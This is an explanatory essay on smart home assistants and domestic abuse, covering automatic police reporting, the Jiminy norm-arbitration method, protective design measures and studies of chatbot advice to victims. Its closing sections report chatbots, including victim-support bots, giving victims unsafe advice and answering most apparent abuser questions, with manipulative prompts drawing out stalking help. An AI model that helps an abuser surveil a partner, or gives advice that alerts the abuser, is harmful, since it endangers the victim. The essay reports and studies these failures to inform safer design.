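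Some of these worries predate the case. *The Privacy Threat From Always-On Microphones Like the Amazon Echo* (Stanley, 2017), an article published by the American Civil Liberties Union in January 2017, describes a dinner party where friends were speculating about presidential assassinations, as if for a screenplay. When they noticed the host's Echo, they began to joke about it, and the host unplugged it. Its presence had changed the conversation even though it had done nothing. Stanley argued that people need to be certain their devices cannot betray them. A speaker that reported automatically could not offer that certainty. He also recommended processing speech inside the device where possible. This would keep recordings away from the company, but guests would still wonder which words might trigger a call.

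He also gave an example of how household data can mislead. In the Arkansas murder case, a smart water meter recorded the suspect using 140 gallons between one and three in the morning. The prosecution alleged that he had been washing away blood. The suspect said the meter's clock was wrong and that he had filled his hot tub in the afternoon.

Privacy has also protected abusers. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) uses the legal scholar Schneider's phrase "the violence of privacy", which describes how outsiders have been slower to intervene in violence at home than elsewhere. The paper proposes that chatbots may have a similar double standard and sets out to test whether they refuse violent content about a partner less often than the same content about a stranger.

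A woman whose partner is beating her gains little from a rule that keeps everyone else out of the home, but she may need privacy from both her partner and the company when she is planning to leave. Privacy is therefore a weak objection to interrupting an assault that somebody already knows about, and a much stronger objection to routinely analysing what happens in every home to find assaults.

### Assaults, threats, patterns and predictions

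The case for an automatic report is strongest during an assault. The harm is serious, the police may be able to stop it, and the victim may be unable to decide whether to call them. Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking because they assume most would agree. That assumption is less safe here, because many victims don't want the police, but it is reasonable when someone's life appears to be in danger. A report is then defensible if a person has checked the alarm or if the detector is very rarely wrong.

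A threat usually leaves more time, and words alone can mislead. MTLR's *Should Smart Personal Assistants Ever Report Your Conversations?* describes a 13-year-old boy in Indiana who told Siri he was going to shoot up a school. Siri replied with a list of nearby schools, and the police detained him after he posted a screenshot. He said it was a joke, and the police found he had no access to weapons.

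It also matters whether the person in danger knows about the threat. Tatiana Tarasoff didn't know, whereas a woman whose partner threatens her in the kitchen has heard him. She can judge how serious he is, and she could decide later whether to give the police a recording. If he makes the threat to the assistant while she is out, she can't do either, so the company has more reason to act.

An assistant has much less reason to contact the police on its own initiative about coercive control, because there is often no emergency for officers to interrupt and the victim can usually decide for herself whether to report it. Assistants are also inconsistent even when a woman tells them what is happening. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) tested general-purpose assistants in nine languages and found that the protection a woman received depended on her language and the system she used. It also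 warns that drafting an apology for her to send endorses the abuser's version of events. Assistants that respond so inconsistently to a direct account are unlikely to do better with months of overheard conversation.

A predicted risk is the weakest ground for reporting. The three scholars think that a highly accurate prediction of imminent violence should go to the police, and that makers would find it hard to defend ignoring any risk above the background level. But a great many homes would be above that level, and in most of them nobody would have done anything wrong. Mistakes would also be hard to find, because if the police visited and no assault followed, nobody could tell whether the visit had prevented one.

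### When a child is in danger

The objection about consent mostly disappears when someone is attacking a small child, so an outsider has more reason to act.

Even when a child may be at risk, the detector has to be accurate. A scream isn't stronger evidence of abuse because it comes from a child, and a mistaken report could start an inquiry that frightens the whole family.

The decision is harder when a man attacks a mother while her child is in the next room. The child may also be in danger, which is a reason to report a serious assault sooner. But the mother could lose her children because of the report. And if a child's presence were always enough to justify a report, mothers would have less say over calls to the police than other women. Teenagers are different, because a fifteen-year-old can often say whether she wants help and from whom.

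### The Jiminy proposal

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes that the software settle such conflicts by combining the views of everyone with an interest in the decision. Each of these stakeholders supplies norms in advance. The system then uses formal argumentation, a method from logic for working out which arguments can be accepted together when some of them conflict.

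In one example, a smart home detects marijuana in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The parents want to handle it themselves. The manufacturer wants to obey the law but doesn't want to report customers unless it has to. The legal norm is to alert the police. The teenager can argue that the drug is for medical use, but the home has detected that it isn't.

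That leaves one set of arguments for calling the police and another against. The system chooses between them by ranking the values behind the arguments. If legality ranks highest, one method of comparing the sets favours the call, while another leaves them tied.

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, dropped the ranking of values and used four steps instead:

1. The system works out what each stakeholder's norms require separately. If the results don't conflict, it stops.
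2. It puts all the arguments together and looks for sets that can defend themselves. The arguments in such a set don't defeat one another, and they defeat every outside argument that defeats one of them. If these sets contain no conflicting duties, it stops.
3. It merges the norms, so that a conclusion from one stakeholder's norm can trigger another's. This may settle the matter or create new conflicts.
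4. It applies rules, written in advance, about which stakeholder takes precedence in which situation.

Their running example is a smart speaker in Norway that has found information about a grave danger to society. The stakeholders are the law, the maker and a "human user". The first three steps don't settle what to do, and the third adds a new conflict. The fourth gives the law precedence, so the speaker reports the danger even though this compromises the user's privacy.

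*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes the method in a review of earlier work and suggests that arguments may also make a decision easier to explain to people.

### One quarrel and several lists of stakeholders

The following case is invented to show how the method works. Nora and Paul, the couple from the earlier example, are quarrelling in the kitchen. The speaker picks up a scream and a crash, and nobody asks it for help. There are three stakeholders:

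- Paul, who holds the account, wants the speaker to keep the household's sounds private.
- The maker has two norms. A scream with a crash counts as a suspected assault, and the speaker should call the police about suspected assaults.
- The law allows a company to disclose private information about a suspected assault.

The first step doesn't resolve the case because Paul's norm conflicts with the maker's. In the second step, their arguments defeat each other, which leaves two possible outcomes. The third step combines the maker's finding of a suspected assault with the law's permission to disclose. Under the method's rules, a permission defeats a duty, so Paul's argument fails and the smart speaker calls the police.

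Once Nora is included, there is also her norm that the speaker must not call the police unless she asks. The law's permission overrides a claim to privacy, but not her instruction. Her argument and the maker's defeat each other, so the conflict has to be settled at the fourth step.

| Whose norms the system uses | Rule of precedence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and the law | Not needed | No call |
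| Paul, the maker and the law | Not needed | Call |
| Paul, Nora, the maker and the law | Nora before the maker | No call |
| Paul, Nora, the maker and the law | The maker before Nora | Call |

The disagreement is the same in every row. In principle, Liao and colleagues want everyone affected to have a say, including people who just share a space with the device. But their example has only one human user, and the 2018 version groups the parents and the teenager as "the family". If Nora and Paul had to share one set of norms, Paul would probably write it, because he set up the speaker. An adult would have to supply norms for a young child, and that adult might be the attacker.

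Researchers disagree about who should be on the list. *Automation of Smart Homes with Multiple Rule Sources* (2024) counts anyone who can affect decisions about the home or be affected by them, which could include neighbours and local authorities. *RobotValues* (2026), a set of test scenarios for household robots, counts only people directly affected by the robot's immediate choice, and living in the home is not enough. Both definitions would include Nora, but the narrower one might exclude a child asleep upstairs, even though the police visit could lead to a child protection inquiry.

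Household employees are also easy to forget. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), domestic workers in the United Kingdom described AI cameras that could interpret their behaviour, emotions and routines, often without their knowledge or consent. A nanny in Nora's house might have seen more of the quarrel than the speaker picked up, but the system would not reflect her norms unless somebody asked her about them.

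Even a complete list would not deal with false alarms. In the 2023 example, the danger is a given fact that no norm can override. If the scream in Nora's kitchen came from the television, the system would go through the same steps and could still call the police.

The method's openness could also be dangerous, because stakeholders' norms are meant to be public and the system is supposed to explain its decisions. If Paul asked why the speaker had not called anyone, a truthful explanation would include Nora's instruction about the police, and he would learn that she had been preparing for an attack.

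## What can an assistant do for a victim without reporting on its own?

An assistant can put a victim in touch with someone she trusts, keep her requests private, show her who is controlling the devices and answer her questions. She decides what happens next, so these measures avoid the main objection to automatic reports. But many of them depend on an account that may belong to the abuser, who could switch them off or see that she has used them.

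### Needs that change over time

*Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (Alshehri, Ben Salem and Ding, 2020) divides abuse through smart home devices into four phases, because a victim needs different things from the devices in each.

| Phase | What happens | What the victim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Somebody buys a device and sets it up | Clear information about what it can do, and a set-up that involves everyone in the home |
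| Recognising | She begins to notice how her partner uses it | Signs of remote access, and of who is giving the commands |
| Acting | She collects evidence and looks for help | Reliable records, and a way to seek help without leaving traces |
| Living apart | She and the abuser separate | Immediate removal of his access |

Alshehri and colleagues start earlier than previous researchers, at the purchase of a device rather than when the abuser already controls it, because whoever sets up a device usually gains the most control over it. They also found that published recommendations contradict one another, because a measure that works in one phase can do harm in another.

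One proposal is to give devices a safety mode triggered by signs of abuse, but it does not specify what those signs would be or whom the device should contact. Such a mode would depend on the same unreliable detection as an automatic report. An abuser who noticed the device change modes would also know that something had triggered it.

### Designing for an abuser who lives in the home

*Coercive Control Resistant Design* (Burne James, Franklin and colleagues, 2019), an IBM guide for designers, describes three ways a company can respond to abuse: ignoring it, controlling the victim, or empowering her. A setting that tells her when someone changes her account counts as empowering because she can decide what to do about it, whereas software that detects abuse and automatically reports it to the police counts as controlling.

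That is a good rule for a victim who has time to weigh her options, but less so for one who is unconscious. The guide describes its writers as technologists, not specialists in abuse. They invented its examples after talking to victims and experts, and did not test whether products that follow the advice are safer.

Security engineers often use a threat model, a list of ways someone could attack a system, to find weaknesses before a product goes on sale. When they write these lists, they usually assume the attacker is an outsider. Alshehri and colleagues cite a review of 44 papers on smart home security, none of which covered partner violence.

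Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025), in *Threat Me Right*, propose a model for attackers who already have access. They call it HARMS, for harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. When they applied it to a smart speaker, they found at least one problem under every heading. An abuser could have the speaker read out hateful messages, or give commands that run through the owner's account. He could give another adult a child's account and then use the parental controls on her. He could also delete her appointments to make her seem forgetful, or read what she has asked the speaker.

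The researchers also analysed the speaker with STRIDE, an older model from Microsoft. STRIDE was better at finding ways to tamper with the hardware, but it has no category for harassment. This was a single worked example, so it doesn't show that designers who use HARMS make safer products. Still, a company could easily fix a problem like the child's account before launch if somebody thought to look for it.

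### A phrase the victim chooses in advance

A victim could choose an ordinary sentence, such as "Remind me to ring Carol about the curtains", and tell the assistant beforehand what to do when she says it. The assistant might then phone a friend or the police while replying as if it had only set a reminder. Because she would have requested the call, the software would not have to decide whether an argument was abusive.

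The best evidence for using a disguised phrase to call for help is indirect. Emma-Louise Kelly's call through Siri worked, but she used a plain command that her attacker could also understand. A disguised phrase, such as a sentence about curtains, might avoid alerting him. But if the assistant failed to recognise it, a victim couldn't keep repeating it without making her partner suspicious. If the phrase were very common, somebody might say it without meaning to call for help.

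Alexa customers can already create their own commands, but an abuser who can open the account could find the phrase in the settings and delete it. Worse, he could change what it does, so that the victim would say it and wait for help that wasn't coming. The company would therefore have to store the phrase where he couldn't see it and give her a safe way to test it, though he could still unplug the speaker.

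### A trusted contact

A friend who receives an alert can ring with an excuse, come to the house or call the police. The friend may also have information that software can't detect, such as whether the victim wants the police at all. But a worried brother might confront the abuser, so the victim and her contact need to agree in advance what an alert means.

Victims also need a way to communicate without the abuser noticing. Khandkar, Turk and colleagues (2025) built an Android app for people in this position, described in *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers*. Among other situations, they consider a home where one person runs the Wi-Fi, cameras and smart speakers. Services such as WhatsApp encrypt messages, but they use the network to set up a conversation, and a notification can still appear on a locked phone.

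To set up SecureWhispers, the victim and her friend hold their phones together and shake them. The motion sensors in both phones record almost the same movements. Each phone filters out the small differences using a Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies, and turns the result into a secret key. The phones send each other nothing while doing this, so an abuser has no traffic to see. The app then uses the key to disguise messages between the victim and her friend.

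An outsider must not be able to guess the key. Engineers measure unpredictability in bits of entropy, and a perfectly random byte has 8. The keys had 7.798 bits per byte, and a minute of movement could produce more than 256 bits in total, enough to resist ordinary attempts to try every possible key. The two phones produced matching keys in about 92 percent of attempts when someone shook them by hand, and in 86 to 91 percent when someone walked with both in a pocket.

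Eight people helped design the app and reviewed it positively. The researchers chose them for their experience of sensitive situations in general, so some or all may not have been abuse victims. The design also assumes an adversary who mostly watches and listens. An abuser who makes the victim unlock her phone could find the app, and spyware could capture a message as she types it. She also has to meet her friend in person first, which may be difficult if the abuser controls where she goes.

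### Settings private to each resident

An assistant could give each adult a private profile that the account holder could not open. The profile would hold that person's requests, contacts and alerts, and the assistant would select it by recognising their voice.

Alshehri and colleagues want partners to have equal access to the devices in their home. That makes sense for the heating and lights, because it would stop one person from controlling them alone. But equal access to a shared history would still let an abuser see a victim's search for a refuge. An assistant therefore needs to let partners share control of the house while giving each of them control of their own personal information.

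The assistant also needs to know who lives in the home. One proposal is to ask the buyer about other residents during set-up, but Alshehri and colleagues note that this depends on an honest answer. An abuser could claim to live alone. It would be safer to let any adult create a profile from their own phone without the account holder's approval, and to stop the account holder from turning it into a child's account. A visitor or former partner could also create a profile, so a profile alone should not give anyone control of the devices.

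IBM's guide adds that before people take an action, they should know who will see it. In one of its examples, a man secretly buys clothes through a shared shopping account, and the app immediately notifies his abusive partner. She then limits his access to money for a week. A warning before he paid could have prevented this.

Private profiles don't help if the abuser forces the victim to open hers. He could also buy a different product. Some researchers have proposed safety labels for smart home devices, similar to nutrition labels on food, but Alshehri and colleagues warn that an abuser might use them to avoid devices with protective features.

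### Records that help both sides

In another of IBM's examples, Rob turns the heating up to 22 degrees. His partner Angus keeps turning it down to 17 from his phone, and Rob starts to doubt his own memory. The guide suggests that the thermostat show who last changed the temperature and when, and that Rob be able to override remote changes by hand. This would help victims like those in Stephenson and colleagues' study, who couldn't prove who was controlling the heating.

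The guide goes further and recommends that no single user be able to rewrite the history, and that all users be notified when someone changes a shared device. It acknowledges that this seems to contradict its advice on privacy. It proposes letting users choose, but that doesn't resolve the conflict when an abuser wants to see everything and his victim wants to hide a call for help.

Alshehri and colleagues describe the same conflict in proposals about usage history. If devices delete it regularly, the victim can hide her plans to escape, but she may lose evidence and the abuser can hide what he did. A permanent history gives her evidence, but it also lets him read about her plans and reduces privacy in homes without abuse.

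A single rule for all records is therefore a mistake, because some are much more useful to one side than the other.

| Record | How it could help the victim | How it could help the abuser |
|---|---|---|
| Who changed the heating | Proves that she didn't imagine it | May show that she is at home |
| Who watched the camera | Proves that he was watching | Shows that she has checked the video |
| When the front door opened | May prove that he came in | Shows when she goes out |
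| What each person asked the assistant | May preserve a threat he made through it | Shows that she looked for help |
| Who has access to the devices | Reveals a login she didn't know about | Reveals a friend or adviser she has added |

Remote changes to the heating and remote viewing of cameras are good candidates for a lasting record that every adult in the home can read. Questions to the assistant should be visible only to the person who asked them. It is harder to decide who should see the door's record, because it could prove that an abuser broke a restraining order, but he could also learn from it that the victim went to see a lawyer. A company could keep a copy that only a court could open, but the victim would have to wait for it, and other customers might not want the company to keep one.

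A record can also point to the wrong person. If Angus used Rob's phone to turn down the heating, the thermostat might list Rob as the person who did it, which would make Angus's story more convincing. The record should therefore show which phone or speaker sent the command, without presenting this as proof of who gave it.

### Ending a former partner's access

After a separation, a victim needs a quick way to remove the abuser from every device and to check that it worked. In a test that Alshehri and colleagues cite, 16 of 19 popular smart home devices could let former users keep their access after the owner removed them or changed the password, because the change took effect late or not at all. The test is at least six years old, so current devices may be better. But it shows that a "remove" button can give a victim false confidence. If she then stops taking precautions, she may be in more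 danger than if there were no button.

Alshehri and colleagues recommend that device makers treat removing a person's access as urgent, even if this makes the product slightly less convenient. Removal should also be simple. In an example from IBM's guide, Jessica gets a restraining order against Sue, who had set up Jessica's smart speaker. Sue is still logged in and plays threatening messages through it, and Jessica doesn't know how to remove her.

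In many homes, however, the abuser holds the account, so the same button would let him lock the victim out. The company could instead transfer control of the devices to the person a court has allowed to stay in the home, which would be slower but harder for an abuser to exploit.

Removal is also risky while the couple still live together, because the abuser may notice immediately. It is most useful once she is safe from him, though Alshehri and colleagues point out that separations can take a long time and that parents may have to stay in contact.

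### What companies have adopted

Companies already offer parts of these measures, mostly as conveniences for ordinary households. Features that would protect a victim from the account holder are largely missing.

| Measure | What companies offer | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen phrase | Custom commands on Alexa | A phrase the account holder can't find or change |
| Trusted contact | Amazon's emergency contacts, OpenAI's trusted contact for ChatGPT, and safety apps such as Noonlight | A contact hidden from the speaker's account holder; SecureWhispers is a prototype |
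| Private settings | Google's Voice Match and Guest Mode | A profile the account holder can't block or restrict |
| Visible records | Activity histories for cameras and locks | A record of who controlled a device that no resident can delete |
| Ending access | Removal of other users by a Google Admin | Immediate removal from every device, and transfer of control to a victim |

### How well language models advise victims

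A victim can also ask an assistant how to stop someone from watching her. Two studies of such advice, published in February and July 2026, tested text chatbots rather than home assistants.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) used questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora to test two general-purpose models and two chatbots for victims of partner violence, Ruth and Aimee. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from a Reddit forum about stalking and tested newer models in September 2025, along with Ruth and HopeChat, another chatbot for victims.

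| | Prakash and colleagues | Tabassum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ruth, Aimee | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth, HopeChat |
| Victims' questions | 139 for GPT-4o, 43 for each of the others | 50 for each system |
| Answers rated | 268 | 250 |
| Raters | Two researchers | Two computer scientists for accuracy; two social work specialists and a computer scientist for support and attention to risk |
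| Main results | 86% had at least one fault; 60% were unsafe | 19.6% contained damaging advice; 16.8% were fully correct and complete |

The difference between 60 and 19.6 percent doesn't mean that the newer models were three times as safe, because the two teams counted different problems. Prakash and colleagues often rated an answer unsafe because it left out a warning, for example that the abuser might react badly to a change. Tabassum and colleagues counted damaging recommendations, such as resetting a device without first thinking about evidence or retaliation. Within each study, the raters agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.73 for safety in Prakash and colleagues' study and 0.60 for accuracy in Tabassum and colleagues' study.

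Many of the mistakes were advice that would make sense against a stranger. In 19 answers, the models in Prakash and colleagues' study recommended securing the Wi-Fi when the abuser apparently lived in the home or had installed spyware. In 21, they suggested a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, for problems it doesn't solve. In Tabassum and colleagues' study, Claude, GPT and Ruth told victims to unblock an abuser on Facebook to recover old messages, but didn't address the danger of renewed contact.

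The specialised chatbots were not reliably better. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth, but Tabassum and colleagues found that 44 percent of its answers failed to take proper account of risk, the highest share among the five systems. The raters agreed less on this measure, so the exact figure is uncertain. HopeChat gave fewer dangerous instructions partly because it gave fewer instructions overall, and more than half of its answers contained no substantial technical help.

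Victims may not notice these faults. Prakash and colleagues asked 114 people who had experienced abuse through technology to rate how confident they would be in following the advice. They gave Aimee the highest average rating, although the experts had judged 74 percent of its answers unsafe, the highest share of any system. The lowest was 54 percent, for GPT-4o. The participants did raise concerns, and their comments mentioned fear of making the abuse worse 72 times.

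These error rates are probably out of date for general-purpose models, which have improved since. Prakash and colleagues also tested single answers, whereas in a real conversation the user could mention that her husband can see her phone. But they had told the general-purpose models to put the victim's safety first, which an ordinary user might not think to do. Web searches were also unsafe, as Tabassum and colleagues found damaging advice in 17.3 percent of the relevant pages they checked.

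They recommend that chatbots begin with steps a victim can reverse and explain the risks before suggesting anything an abuser might notice. If Nora asks how to remove Paul from the doorbell, the assistant should warn her that he may find out and suggest saving any evidence first. It could also direct her to an advocate. Paul could more easily overhear this longer answer on a speaker, so the assistant should offer to continue on a device he can't access.

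The advice could also go through a trained advocate. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, in *Responsibly Assisting Technology-Facilitated Abuse Survivor Support Ecosystem Stakeholders with Generative AI*, propose AI tools for the people who support victims. One participant wanted the tool to warn that a change "might alert the other person". An advocate could correct a bad answer before it reached the victim, but the victim would first have to find an advocate.

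### Chatbots that help abusers

In October 2026, Mehrotra's *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* reported that chatbots could help stalkers spy on their victims. The article covers the same four systems as Prakash and colleagues' study, which is probably its source. The study found that all four could assist an abuser, and that Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the questions that seemed to come from abusers. That fraction may rest on very few answers, because the smaller question set the researchers used for these chatbots included only six such questions. Another research report, described by a co-author in Live Science's *AI chatbots are turbocharging violence against women and girls*, also found chatbots giving personalised advice on stalking.

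A chatbot can refuse to help someone install spyware and still explain to a victim how to find it. Deciding what a home assistant should refuse is harder. A man who asks for an alert whenever the front door opens could be worried about burglars or trying to stop his wife from leaving.
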